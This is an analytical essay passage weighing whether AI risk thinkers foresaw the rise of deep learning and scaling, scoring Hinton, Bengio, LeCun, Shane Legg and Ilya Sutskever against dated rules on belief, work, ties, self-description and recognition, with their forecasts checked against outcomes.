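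The 2070 date also counts against his foresight. He had staked his career on neural networks and still did not expect them to advance so quickly. He told the BBC in 2026 that his estimate of how soon a catastrophe could come had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20, and then to perhaps 10 or less.

According to a comment under *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, Hinton became alarmed while developing a training method closer to how a brain might learn, when he concluded that backpropagation would be better than any method inspired by the brain. If so, his fear came from the success of neural networks and had nothing to do with his decision to back them. The same could happen to many researchers. Suppose that ten back large networks early, that none of them fears a catastrophe, and that six become alarmed when they see how well the networks work. AI risk thinkers would then get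 credit for 60 per cent of this group's foresight if we ignore when each person became worried, but for none of it if we count people only from that date.

Dated membership can wrongly exclude people, because private worries leave no record. That error can be corrected if an old letter or blog post turns up showing that someone was worried in 2009, whereas a remark from 2023 can never be evidence of what its author thought in 2012. Dated membership also allows for people who leave. Torres spent ten years in the movement, much of it on AI safety, and became a harsh critic of it, but an undated rule would still count Torres as a member.

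### Bengio, LeCun and belonging to both groups

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton for their work on neural networks. Early in their careers they worked together at Bell Labs on a network that read handwritten cheques. Bengio later helped bring the attention mechanism to machine translation, and the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, built on that work. In 2023 Bengio signed both the statement on extinction and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He signed them eleven years after AlexNet, so his public campaign cannot make him a risk thinker at the time of the deep learning breakthrough.

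LeCun, who became head of AI research at Facebook in 2013, was still unconvinced in 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He had certainly met the argument, and he fails the belief rule whether or not membership is tied to a date. He, Bengio and Hinton had similar careers and made much the same bet on neural networks, so making that bet did not require a fear of AI and does not alone lead to one. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* adds that all three took up neural networks largely because they resembled the brain, and that they did not predict the speed of recent progress. They deserve more credit for backing neural networks than for foreseeing the effects of scale.

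Hinton remained a machine learning researcher after he began to warn about extinction. The belief rule concerns only a person's opinion, so someone can meet it and stay in the mainstream. The same is true of the rules on work and recognition. David Krueger, for instance, trained in deep learning under Bengio from 2013, became a professor of machine learning in Montreal and founded an organisation that campaigns for an indefinite moratorium on AI development. Rules on ties and self-description would force a choice between the mainstream and AI risk only if each person could have just one employer and one label.

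*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that a strong majority of the machine learning researchers it surveyed wanted AI safety research to be prioritised. If that opinion were enough to make someone an AI risk thinker, most mainstream researchers would qualify, leaving little difference between risk thinkers and the mainstream.

*What holds AI safety together*, by a group of social science doctoral students, finds a similar mixture in who writes papers with whom. It maps the 1,815 people who wrote 200 AI safety papers and measures how often each lies on the shortest chain of collaborators between two others. Fewer than 10 per cent had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of the best-connected quarter. The paper compares the field to a trading zone, where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge and money but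 keep their independence. The students chose the 200 papers by hand, and one commenter expected that adding those from fellowship programmes would at least double the collection. People who write many papers also have more chances to change employer and to connect colleagues, so part of the pattern would appear in any field.

If a person can belong to both groups, one correct forecast counts for both, and the groups' shares of the correct forecasts can add up to more than 100 per cent. If not, someone has to decide which membership explains the forecast. That is easy for Hinton in 2012, when he belonged to only one group, but much harder for a researcher who already had both a technical view and a fear of catastrophe.

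The same five tests apply to Legg, Sutskever, Amodei and Gwern, each at the date of his own forecast or bet. The table shows Hinton's results at two dates.

| Rule | What satisfies it | Hinton in 2012 | Hinton since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A chance of AI catastrophe of 10 per cent or more, or a statement that it is among the greatest dangers | No known evidence | Yes |
| Work | Research or writing with the stated aim of reducing that chance | No known evidence | Yes, including a 2024 letter supporting a Californian AI safety bill |
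| Ties | Money or a job from the community's organisations, or regular activity in its forums and meetings | No known evidence | Doubtful; a signature on a statement is a weak tie |
| Self-description | Calling oneself part of the community, or naming risk reduction as a main aim | No known evidence | Yes, on the second ground |
| Recognition | Informed people with no stake in the argument call the person a risk thinker | No known evidence | Yes |
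| Mainstream researcher as well? | Publications, conferences and employers in machine learning | Yes | Yes |

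## Shane Legg: an early date for human-level AI and an early worry about it

Legg published a forecast of human-level AI in December 2009, almost three years before AlexNet, and he had written about the dangers of such a machine eighteen months earlier. This timing supports counting him as an AI risk thinker in a way that it doesn't for Hinton. It is harder to tell whether he foresaw scaling or only predicted a date.

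### A date from hardware and neuroscience

In 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a theoretical neuroscience centre at University College London. Each December he reviewed his own predictions on his blog. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote that he had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025 for ten years. He still thought 2025 the most likely year, but his expected year (the probability-weighted average) was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. His 90 per cent range ran from 2018 to 2036. Al Fin (2009) repeated these figures the same month in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, which rules out a later edit, but the only evidence that Legg had held this view for ten years is his own statement.

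Legg's argument began with hardware. He had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, using their scores on LINPACK, a test that times a machine as it solves a large set of equations. He predicted about 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and thought 10^20 likely before 2030. In November 2020 the leader of the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by the same test, was Japan's Fugaku at 4.4 × 10^17. The first machine on the list to pass 10^18 was the American Frontier in June 2022. Legg's prediction was therefore too high by a factor of about 2.3, or early by a year and a half, which is a small error after a decade in which speeds rose several hundredfold. But the prediction was not bold, since IBM was already discussing such a machine and Legg described the target as fairly mainstream.

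He had explained why these speeds mattered in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives a crude estimate of 10^16 operations a second. If that was a hundred times too low, he wrote, people would have to wait ten years for a fast enough computer. A machine running at 10^18 would match a brain even on that higher estimate, so he concluded in 2009 that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle. Researchers still needed the right algorithms, though faster machines would help them search for these and let them use less efficient ones.

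He expected neuroscience to supply some of these algorithms. He thought the brain, seen from a distance, had "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. It seemed to use a form of temporal difference learning, in which a learner keeps correcting its earlier predictions of reward using its later ones. When Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand this system within ten years, they said they almost did already.

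Legg called the cortex, which handles perception, language and planning, "the really tough nut to crack". He doubted that neuroscientists studying it would help AI much for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years, through deep belief networks (layered networks that learn to model their data, usually one layer at a time) and several related methods.

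### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, was the first reader to comment, and he thought the range was too narrow. He wrote that if people with similar ability and knowledge would give very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he could assign a 90 per cent probability to 2018 to 2036. Legg replied that he knew few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to use it to design AI and also thought about the growth of computing power. The very few he had asked roughly agreed with him, but he admitted that selection bias probably affected both whom he asked and who studied all these subjects.

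Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90 per cent figure. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that cognitive science seemed shaky and speculative to him, and that the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

Shulman had the better argument. Legg had defined the qualified judges so narrowly that hardly anyone remained except people who shared his outlook. Other well-informed people disagreed with him much more than Tenenbaum may have. In the 2000s, 26 contributors to an American volume on converging technologies, who had a professional interest in future technology, gave a median date of 2085 for AI equivalent to a human brain. Legg may still be right about the date, but if such AI arrived between 2018 and 2036, that single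 outcome wouldn't show that he was justified in being 90 per cent confident rather than 50. The objection also came from someone who worried about AI risk, so people in that community did not all share Legg's timetable.

### What the 2011 curve implies

On 31 December 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged: a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing as drastic as a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of later dates, so its mean falls after its mode, the most likely date. Legg did not state the median, the date by which the chance reaches one half, but it lies between the two.

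We can work it out. Counted from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, then

mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 14

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 17

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 17/14, so σ² is about 0.129 and σ about 0.36. That makes μ about 2.77 and the median wait, e^μ, about 15.9 years, which puts the median date near 2027. By the same curve, the chance of human-level AI by 2025, Legg's most likely year, was only 36 per cent.

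Earlier in 2011 he had answered questions by email from a LessWrong member who was surveying AI experts. The member asked him by what years he saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no wars or disasters and favourable politics and economics. His answers differ from the curve at both ends.

| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | Year calculated from the December 2011 curve | Legg's answer in the 2011 interview |
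|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2021 | 2018 |
| 50 per cent | 2027 | 2028 |
| 90 per cent | 2036 | 2050 |

The middle dates almost agree, but Legg was much less confident in the interview. There he gave a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2050, whereas his curve puts that chance below 1 per cent. The assumption of peace and prosperity can't explain the difference, since it should have brought the later date forward. Perhaps he answered the email quickly, or perhaps he was less sure than his curve suggested, as Shulman thought he ought to be. The median is the better basis for scoring Legg because he was consistent about it, and the narrowness of the range deserves little credit.

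Later accounts summarize the forecast as an even chance by 2028. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation traces this to the December 2011 blog post and reports that Legg told Patel he still held to it. The figures in the post are slightly different. There, 2028 is the mean, and the curve gives a 57 per cent chance of arrival by then. The even chance comes from the interview.

The December 2011 post also contained a forecast that was easier to check. Legg expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. This would be a system with basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built networks that learned each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them. The nearest match was Gato, a single network built by Legg's own company,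 DeepMind. It could play video games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. It appeared in 2022, more than two years later than Legg had forecast.

### From "human level" to "minimal AGI"

Legg did not define "roughly human level" in the 2009 post. He also predicted that when AI reached that level, sceptics would deny it, which made his forecast harder to prove wrong. In the 2011 interview he called the term "rather vague", because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

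The gap is odd because Legg's thesis proposed a formal measure of intelligence. The measure scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, with the simplest ones counting most. But nobody can calculate it exactly, and Legg wrote that it needed more work before it could become a practical test.

According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He also proposed a test in which a system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of the system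 must search for months without finding a weak point.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company set up an institute in September 2026 to discuss what should follow AGI, which it considers close. On 25 November, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50 per cent and provisionally estimated it at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

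Minimal AGI is a fair reading of "roughly human level", so Legg has not obviously changed his target. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and full AGI takes another three to six years, both will fall inside the range he gave in 2009. The choice of target matters more for his median date, which would then be almost exactly right for minimal AGI but several years too early for full AGI.

The 65 per cent does not follow from the old forecast. On the 2011 curve, the chance of arrival was about 50 per cent by late November 2026 and 57 per cent by the start of 2028. Since, by Legg's own account, human-level AI had not yet arrived, the curve implies a chance of (0.57 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 14 per cent, of its arriving in the next thirteen months. His new figure is more than four times as high. Either he has learned a great deal from recent systems or he has an easier target in mind than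 in 2011. Either way, it is a new forecast, made with much better evidence, and it should not add to the credit he gets for the old one.

### How much of this was about scaling

In 2009, Legg wrote that a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could reach about 10^13 operations a second. He had just read a paper in which weaker versions of those cards trained deep belief networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. Three years later, Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet on two graphics cards.

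In his thesis, Legg also argued that machines could surpass people because they can be much larger and use far more power. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, whereas a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. He pointed out that evolution could not build brains on that scale. He was not arguing that size alone would make machines intelligent.

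Legg came closer to the idea of scaling in a passage of his thesis on the neocortex, which has much the same layered structure throughout, although different regions handle sight, hearing and planning. When scientists rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the region for hearing, and the other way round, each region learned to process what it received. Legg took this as evidence that one learning mechanism does many jobs, and concluded that researchers should find out how the six layers work. He did not conclude that they should build one general learning network and make it enormous, though someone who shared his view and expected cheap computation might have. Elsewhere in the thesis he mentioned artificial neural networks only as one of a dozen or so techniques that might suddenly advance, and he thought nobody could predict when.

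The 2011 interview is the best evidence that Legg did not hold the strong scaling hypothesis. Asked how fast a human-level machine might improve itself, he said that even theoretically optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from more computation, and that "we just don't know". He thought people would first have to discover the design for a human-level system and would then scale it up, which is the weak scaling hypothesis.

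On 31 October 2009, Legg discussed the hardware, the algorithms and the danger together in a talk to about 50 people at UKH+, a British transhumanist group. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of his 43 slides. Legg supposed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at 10^15 operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms based on deep belief networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then work on brain-like designs. Some would get promising results and be given time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop.

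That last step describes what happened to language models well. GPT-2 gave promising results, and OpenAI then used far more computation to train GPT-3. None of Legg's other published forecasts from these years comes closer to how scaling happened. But he expected the groups to be working on brain-like designs, and GPT-3 was a plain network trained to predict text. It had no separate system for learning from reward, which was the part of the brain he thought most useful to copy. Researchers also soon replaced deep belief networks with networks trained with backpropagation alone.

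His defenders can point out that he described whatever would replace the cortex as "hierarchical temporal generative models", meaning layered models that can produce sequences. A language model roughly fits that description, and GPT-2 came out in 2019, within the ten years he allowed. He had also said that this part would come from machine learning, so he was right about at least one thing neuroscience would not provide. Still, he kept looking to the brain for guidance. The abstract of his Oxford Martin School talk, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, promised "useful design insights" for AGI.

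Legg's largest bet was a company with a similar plan. He met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Shane Legg*. In the title of a talk that year, Hassabis called the combination of systems neuroscience and machine learning "a new approach to AGI". Founding such a company two years before AlexNet took conviction that AGI was within reach. But the founders were betting on finding the right combination of methods, with large computers to help, so DeepMind's founding is little evidence of whether Legg expected a simple network to be enough.

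He also had some control over the milestones. In the 2011 interview he said that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and apply its understanding of one game to another. DeepMind became known for a program that learned Atari games from screen pixels.

Legg therefore deserves credit for his date, which may yet prove very accurate, for a hardware forecast that was nearly right, and for holding the weak hypothesis before 2012, when doing so still showed some foresight. He deserves no credit for the strong hypothesis. An index to the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a remark that everyone except Legg was wrong about deep learning's prospects and timing, which is fairer on the timing than on the prospects.

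### Whether he was a risk thinker by December 2009

Legg meets the belief rule, and did so before the forecast. In the last pages of his thesis, submitted in June 2008, he wrote that machine intelligence could bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He argued that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and that people would have too little time to think the problem through if they waited until its arrival seemed very likely. "We need to be seriously working on these things now," he wrote. This passage alone might not satisfy a strict reader, since he gave no probability and did not say the danger was among the greatest.

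He was blunter in comments on Yudkowsky's posts. The comments are undated, though in one he recommends his finished thesis. He reported that most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch one on, he would prefer a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety and which almost certainly would. He ended the Halloween talk by warning that by the early 2020s there would be no practical theory of how to make such a machine friendly. His hope that Tenenbaum was right about the timing fits with this worry, since people seldom hope their own forecasts are wrong unless they fear the outcome.

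If evidence from 2011 is accepted, Legg's interview that year is enough to count him as an AI risk thinker. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly, he put the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He qualifies because he ranked AI first, since his estimate falls on both sides of the 10 per cent threshold and assumes that AI is badly built.

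His record under the work rule is thinner. Nearly all of his thesis is mathematics about AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. Legg said he wanted to show that superintelligent machines were an important subject that scientists could study. He mentioned a doctoral student who was examining whether AIXI could help with safety, and hoped his introduction to the model would encourage others to do the same. A few pages at the end of a thesis and some blog posts satisfy a lenient version of the work rule, but he would meet a strict version only once he was responsible for safety at DeepMind. According to a 2017 article cited in the encyclopedia entry, leading the company's safety work was a significant part of his job.

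Legg meets the criterion of ties more easily than one might expect of someone who thought the Singularity Institute's strategy would almost certainly fail. He recalled hearing Yudkowsky speak in New York in about 2000, and in his thesis he called the institute "perhaps the premier organisation" devoted to safe and beneficial AI. The Oxford notice and The Lecture List both mention his $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian arm in nearly identical words, so both probably copied a biography that Legg supplied. Neither gives the reasons for the award, which may have had more to do with his theory of intelligence than with his few pages on danger. The Swiss National Science Foundation had paid for the research itself.

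Other ties came after the forecast. In 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, as *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) records. His talk was about measuring intelligence. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both donors to the institute, invested in DeepMind. These connections help explain how the company raised money for an aim that most investors would have thought fanciful, but they aren't evidence that Legg was a member of the institute in 2009.

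He kept some distance even while he took part. In the comments he told Yudkowsky that the institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. It was therefore unlikely to build AGI first, he argued, and if it didn't, its careful theory would make no difference. Legg wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", whoever built it. In 2009, a year before he was running an AGI team himself, he proposed that the institute become a kind of investment company that backed several promising teams, dropped those that made no progress and worked on general ideas of safety in the background. Once a team was making serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

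Whether this counts as self-description depends on how one reads the rule. He had named the safety of the first AGI as what mattered most, which is close to naming risk reduction as a main aim, but he spoke to the institute's people as an outsider, and they saw him as one. The LessWrong member who questioned him in 2011 wanted to find out how aware academics were of the risk, and approached Legg as an AI researcher. Recognition of him as a risk thinker is easier to find later. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a LessWrong user asked in *Google may be trying to take over the world* whether anyone had politely talked to Google about not accidentally killing all humans, and Legg's familiarity with the risks came up in the discussion. *Superintelligence FAQ* later cited him as a leading scientist who took the danger seriously, but its purpose was to persuade readers that serious people worried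 about AI, which was a reason to include him.

By December 2009, Legg satisfied the rules on belief and ties, and arguably those on work and self-description. He was also a machine learning researcher with a doctorate, published papers and a post at a respected university, although he said his subject was almost taboo among his colleagues. A scorer who allows double membership should count him on both sides, but one who doesn't will struggle to decide which side produced the forecast, because Legg based it on supercomputer records, neuroscience and machine learning, and took little from the literature on risk.

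Legg said that in 1999, nine years before the thesis in which he warned about human-level AI, he already expected it to arrive in 2025. If we accept this and date the forecast to 1999, there is no evidence that he was worried when he made it. The Halloween talk suggests that his worry came from the predicted date, because he feared that powerful machines would probably arrive before anyone knew how to make them safe.

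## Ilya Sutskever: a bet on large networks made inside machine learning

Legg had written about the dangers of AI before he published his prediction of when it would arrive. Sutskever staked his career on large neural networks first, and there is no known sign that he worried about catastrophe until several years later, so it is hard to credit AlexNet to AI risk thinkers. The case for crediting them with GPT-3 is stronger, because by the time Sutskever worked on it he had written emails about how AGI could go wrong.

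### Ten layers in a tenth of a second

In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released in May 2020, Ilya Sutskever traced his belief in large networks to 2010 or 2011, when he connected a new result in machine learning with a fact about the brain. According to TubeGraph's summary of the interview, the result came from James Martens, who showed in 2010 how to train a deep network without first preparing its layers separately. The fact about the brain is that people can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so the brain has time for only about ten steps in a row. A ten-layer network also works in ten steps, so it should be able to recognise the object too if its layers are large enough.

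This argument shows only that suitable weights exist. Training still has to find them, and the network needs enough examples to learn a general pattern instead of memorising the ones it has seen. Nobody could prove that training would succeed. According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report of an early talk, Sutskever and his fellow speaker admitted that their excitement rested on experiments. Networks of eight to ten layers worked well, but little theory explained why. The argument also covers only quick perception, not problems that take a person an hour.

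In the same interview, he said the field had lacked "conviction", meaning confidence that the known methods would work given enough data and computation. Without it, researchers had little reason to spend months writing fast code for graphics cards, as Krizhevsky did, or to collect far more photographs than existing programs could use, as Fei-Fei Li did. Understanding AI quotes Li as saying that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

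Sutskever spoke of conviction more than seven years after AlexNet, so he was explaining a success in hindsight. AlexNet itself is better evidence of what he believed in 2012. But others shared his conviction. Hinton had believed in neural networks for decades, and Li had built the dataset against advice. Neither had any known connection with the AI risk community at the time.

### "Success is guaranteed"

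Sutskever, Krizhevsky and Hinton founded a company called DNNresearch and sold it to Google within a few months, according to the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*. At Google, Sutskever applied the same approach to translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2014), which he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, describes a network that converts an English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers and produces a French sentence from that list. Five such networks, each with 384 million parameters, together scored 34.81 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.30. The margin was small, but the networks had a vocabulary of only 80,000 words and had hardly been tuned. The paper predicted "much room for improvement" without saying how much or by when.

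In his talk on the paper that December, Sutskever argued that a very big network trained on a big enough dataset was sure to succeed. The argument also appears in University of Toronto lecture slides under the heading "Success is guaranteed". He said much the same in O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, an interview from his years at Google, and in a 2015 podcast quoted in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*. These are his clearest early public statements about scale, made more than five years before GPT-3.

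The guarantee applied to supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. In the O'Reilly interview he called learning without such answers a mystery. GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text, but its training arguably counts as supervised, because the next word of a text serves as the correct answer. Even then, the guarantee covers only the task the network trains on. It gives no reason to expect that a network trained to predict text would also learn to translate or do arithmetic, which made GPT-3 surprising.

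### A costly move to OpenAI

OpenAI began with an email that Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk in May 2015. Altman thought that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In November he proposed a board of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders, which would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever agreed to join on 11 December, the day OpenAI announced itself publicly. He had turned down $6 million a year from Google, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

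Sutskever had given up the money to work on AGI, but his emails suggest that at that point he thought new ideas mattered more than scale. In February 2016 he told Musk that they could not build human-level AI because "we lack key ideas". Large clusters of computers were worth having, he wrote, but played "a less important role" than the top people who produced such ideas.

By June 2017 he had changed his mind. In an update that OpenAI (2024) published during its lawsuit with Musk, he attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly. He wrote that until recently a large cluster could only run many small experiments at once, which gave Google little advantage over a university. Engineers had since learned to train a single network on hundreds of processors, so an experiment could be 100 times larger and take about as long as before. OpenAI was training programs to play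 the video game Dota 2, and found that more computers made them better.

### The forecasts of July 2017

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, his most detailed account of how to build AGI. He wrote that neural networks had been the right approach all along and had only needed modern hardware. But he listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He was stating the weak scaling hypothesis almost three years before GPT-3.

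He expected the breakthrough to come from self-play, in which programs compete in a simulated world and the task gets harder for the others as each one improves. He did not mention predicting text as a route to AGI. The emails from that summer also contain forecasts with dates, which are rare among people credited with foreseeing scaling.

| Forecast in June or July 2017 | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
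| A program beats all humans at one-on-one Dota 2 | August 2017 | Beat the world's best players on 11 August |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) | End of August 2017 | Missed |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates Chinese balls | December 2017 | OpenAI was still planning these demonstrations in December 2018 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
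| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed, but done by 2026 |
| Convincing chatbots exist, though none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Arguably right, since GPT-3 had just appeared |
| Researchers find the algorithm for AGI, if hardware advances as fast as it might | 2023 to 2025 | Missed, by Legg's account of where AI stood in 2026 |

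Sutskever usually predicted advances too early, sometimes by years. He also saw good reason to expect deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a total speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times. On the estimate that training computation doubled every 9.9 months, it grew only about 30 to 70 times over the same period, even counting the extra chips companies bought. He gave no probabilities, and he had a reason to be optimistic, since the same email asked to expand OpenAI from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. OpenAI later chose which emails to publish in its own defence, so the dates are reliable but the selection may flatter the company.

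Sutskever was right that OpenAI would have to spend far more on computation, and he acted on it. He co-wrote the papers on OpenAI's first three GPT models, the third of which had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the first. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he calls this sequence the most pronounced case of progress through scaling. It counts as a successful pre-2020 bet on language models, though he shares the credit with many colleagues, including Amodei, who later recalled Sutskever saying that the models "want to learn".

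### What the early emails show about his worry

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who linked to a Slate Star Codex post and warned that OpenAI's plan to share its work could make AI more dangerous. Sutskever replied within an hour that the post was about a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. He wrote that if one occurred, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. As they came closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open", but sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

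In the email, Sutskever attributed the concern about a hard takeoff to the post and did not say how likely he thought it was. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* therefore overstates the email by treating the concern as his own fear, but he did take it seriously enough to accept a practical conclusion. When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in its own post that March, it left the passage about hard takeoff out of the main text, so the quotation seemed to be only about openness. The full message shows that by January 2016 he knew of an argument from the AI risk community and did not dismiss it.

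The evidence from September 2017 is stronger. Musk was demanding control of a planned for-profit company, and Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an AGI dictatorship. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also reports this passage. The danger they described was a person with too much power, which is a different problem from a machine escaping human control. But they also criticised AI experts who dismiss AI safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI", and compared their own carelessness in the negotiations to that attitude.

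Two months earlier, Sutskever had listed what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI". He named better results, more processors, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage, but not safety research.

### Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence

In May 2023 Sutskever signed the one-sentence statement on extinction from AI. That July, he and Jan Leike took charge of Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, shortly after he left. In his testimony in May 2026, he called the team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED.

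Sutskever's vote to remove Altman in November 2023 is weaker evidence that he worried about AI risk than it may seem. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". One complaint in his memo to the board was about whether a new model had gone through a safety review, but he admitted in his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had known about this only secondhand. The court did not explore his wider views on risk because, as ABC News reports, the judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

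Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). In a public message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A month later he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. At his deposition, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and that the company's purpose was a new and different kind of research. He did not mention safety in either answer.

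He was more open about the danger in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said the whole problem with AGI was its power, and that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly. He wanted companies to build AI that cares about sentient life, and thought limiting the power of the strongest systems would help. He also suggested that such systems are hard to align with human values because they learn those values unreliably, just as they fail to apply other lessons to new situations. If so, the same research could make AI both safer and more capable, which makes it hard to say how much of his company's work is safety work.

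### Whether he counts in 2012, 2016 and 2023

| Rule | 2012 | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No known evidence | Doubtful; he took one argument about risk seriously | Yes |
| Work | No known evidence | No known evidence | Yes, Superalignment |
| Ties | No known evidence | No known evidence | No known evidence |
| Self-description | No known evidence | No known evidence | Yes, through the stated aim of his team |
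| Recognition | No known evidence | No known evidence | Likely; clear by 2024 |
| Mainstream researcher as well? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence for recognition comes from Hinton. Fortune (2024) quotes him contrasting "people interested in safety like Ilya Sutskever" with people interested in profits. Hinton had taught Sutskever and was criticising Altman, so he was not a neutral source. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces Sutskever only as "a renowned machine learning researcher".

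His ties to the risk community were weak even after he became worried. He testified that he had only "vague knowledge" of fellow board member Helen Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. He had once supported removing her from the board after she published an article that praised Anthropic. He was "very unhappy" about a merger with Anthropic that the board discussed in the days after Altman's removal.

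AlexNet and the translation paper therefore belong to mainstream machine learning alone. Sutskever trained in Hinton's laboratory, published at the field's main conferences and worked for Google, and his confidence came from experiments and a comparison with the brain. GPT-3 is harder to place because by September 2017 he believed that AGI was coming, that control of it might decide the future, and that experts were wrong to ignore safety. On a generous reading, he met the belief rule from then on, and GPT-3 could count for both groups. But in the 2017 email he neither gave a probability of catastrophe nor named loss of human control as one of the greatest dangers, so a strict reading would count him only from 2023.

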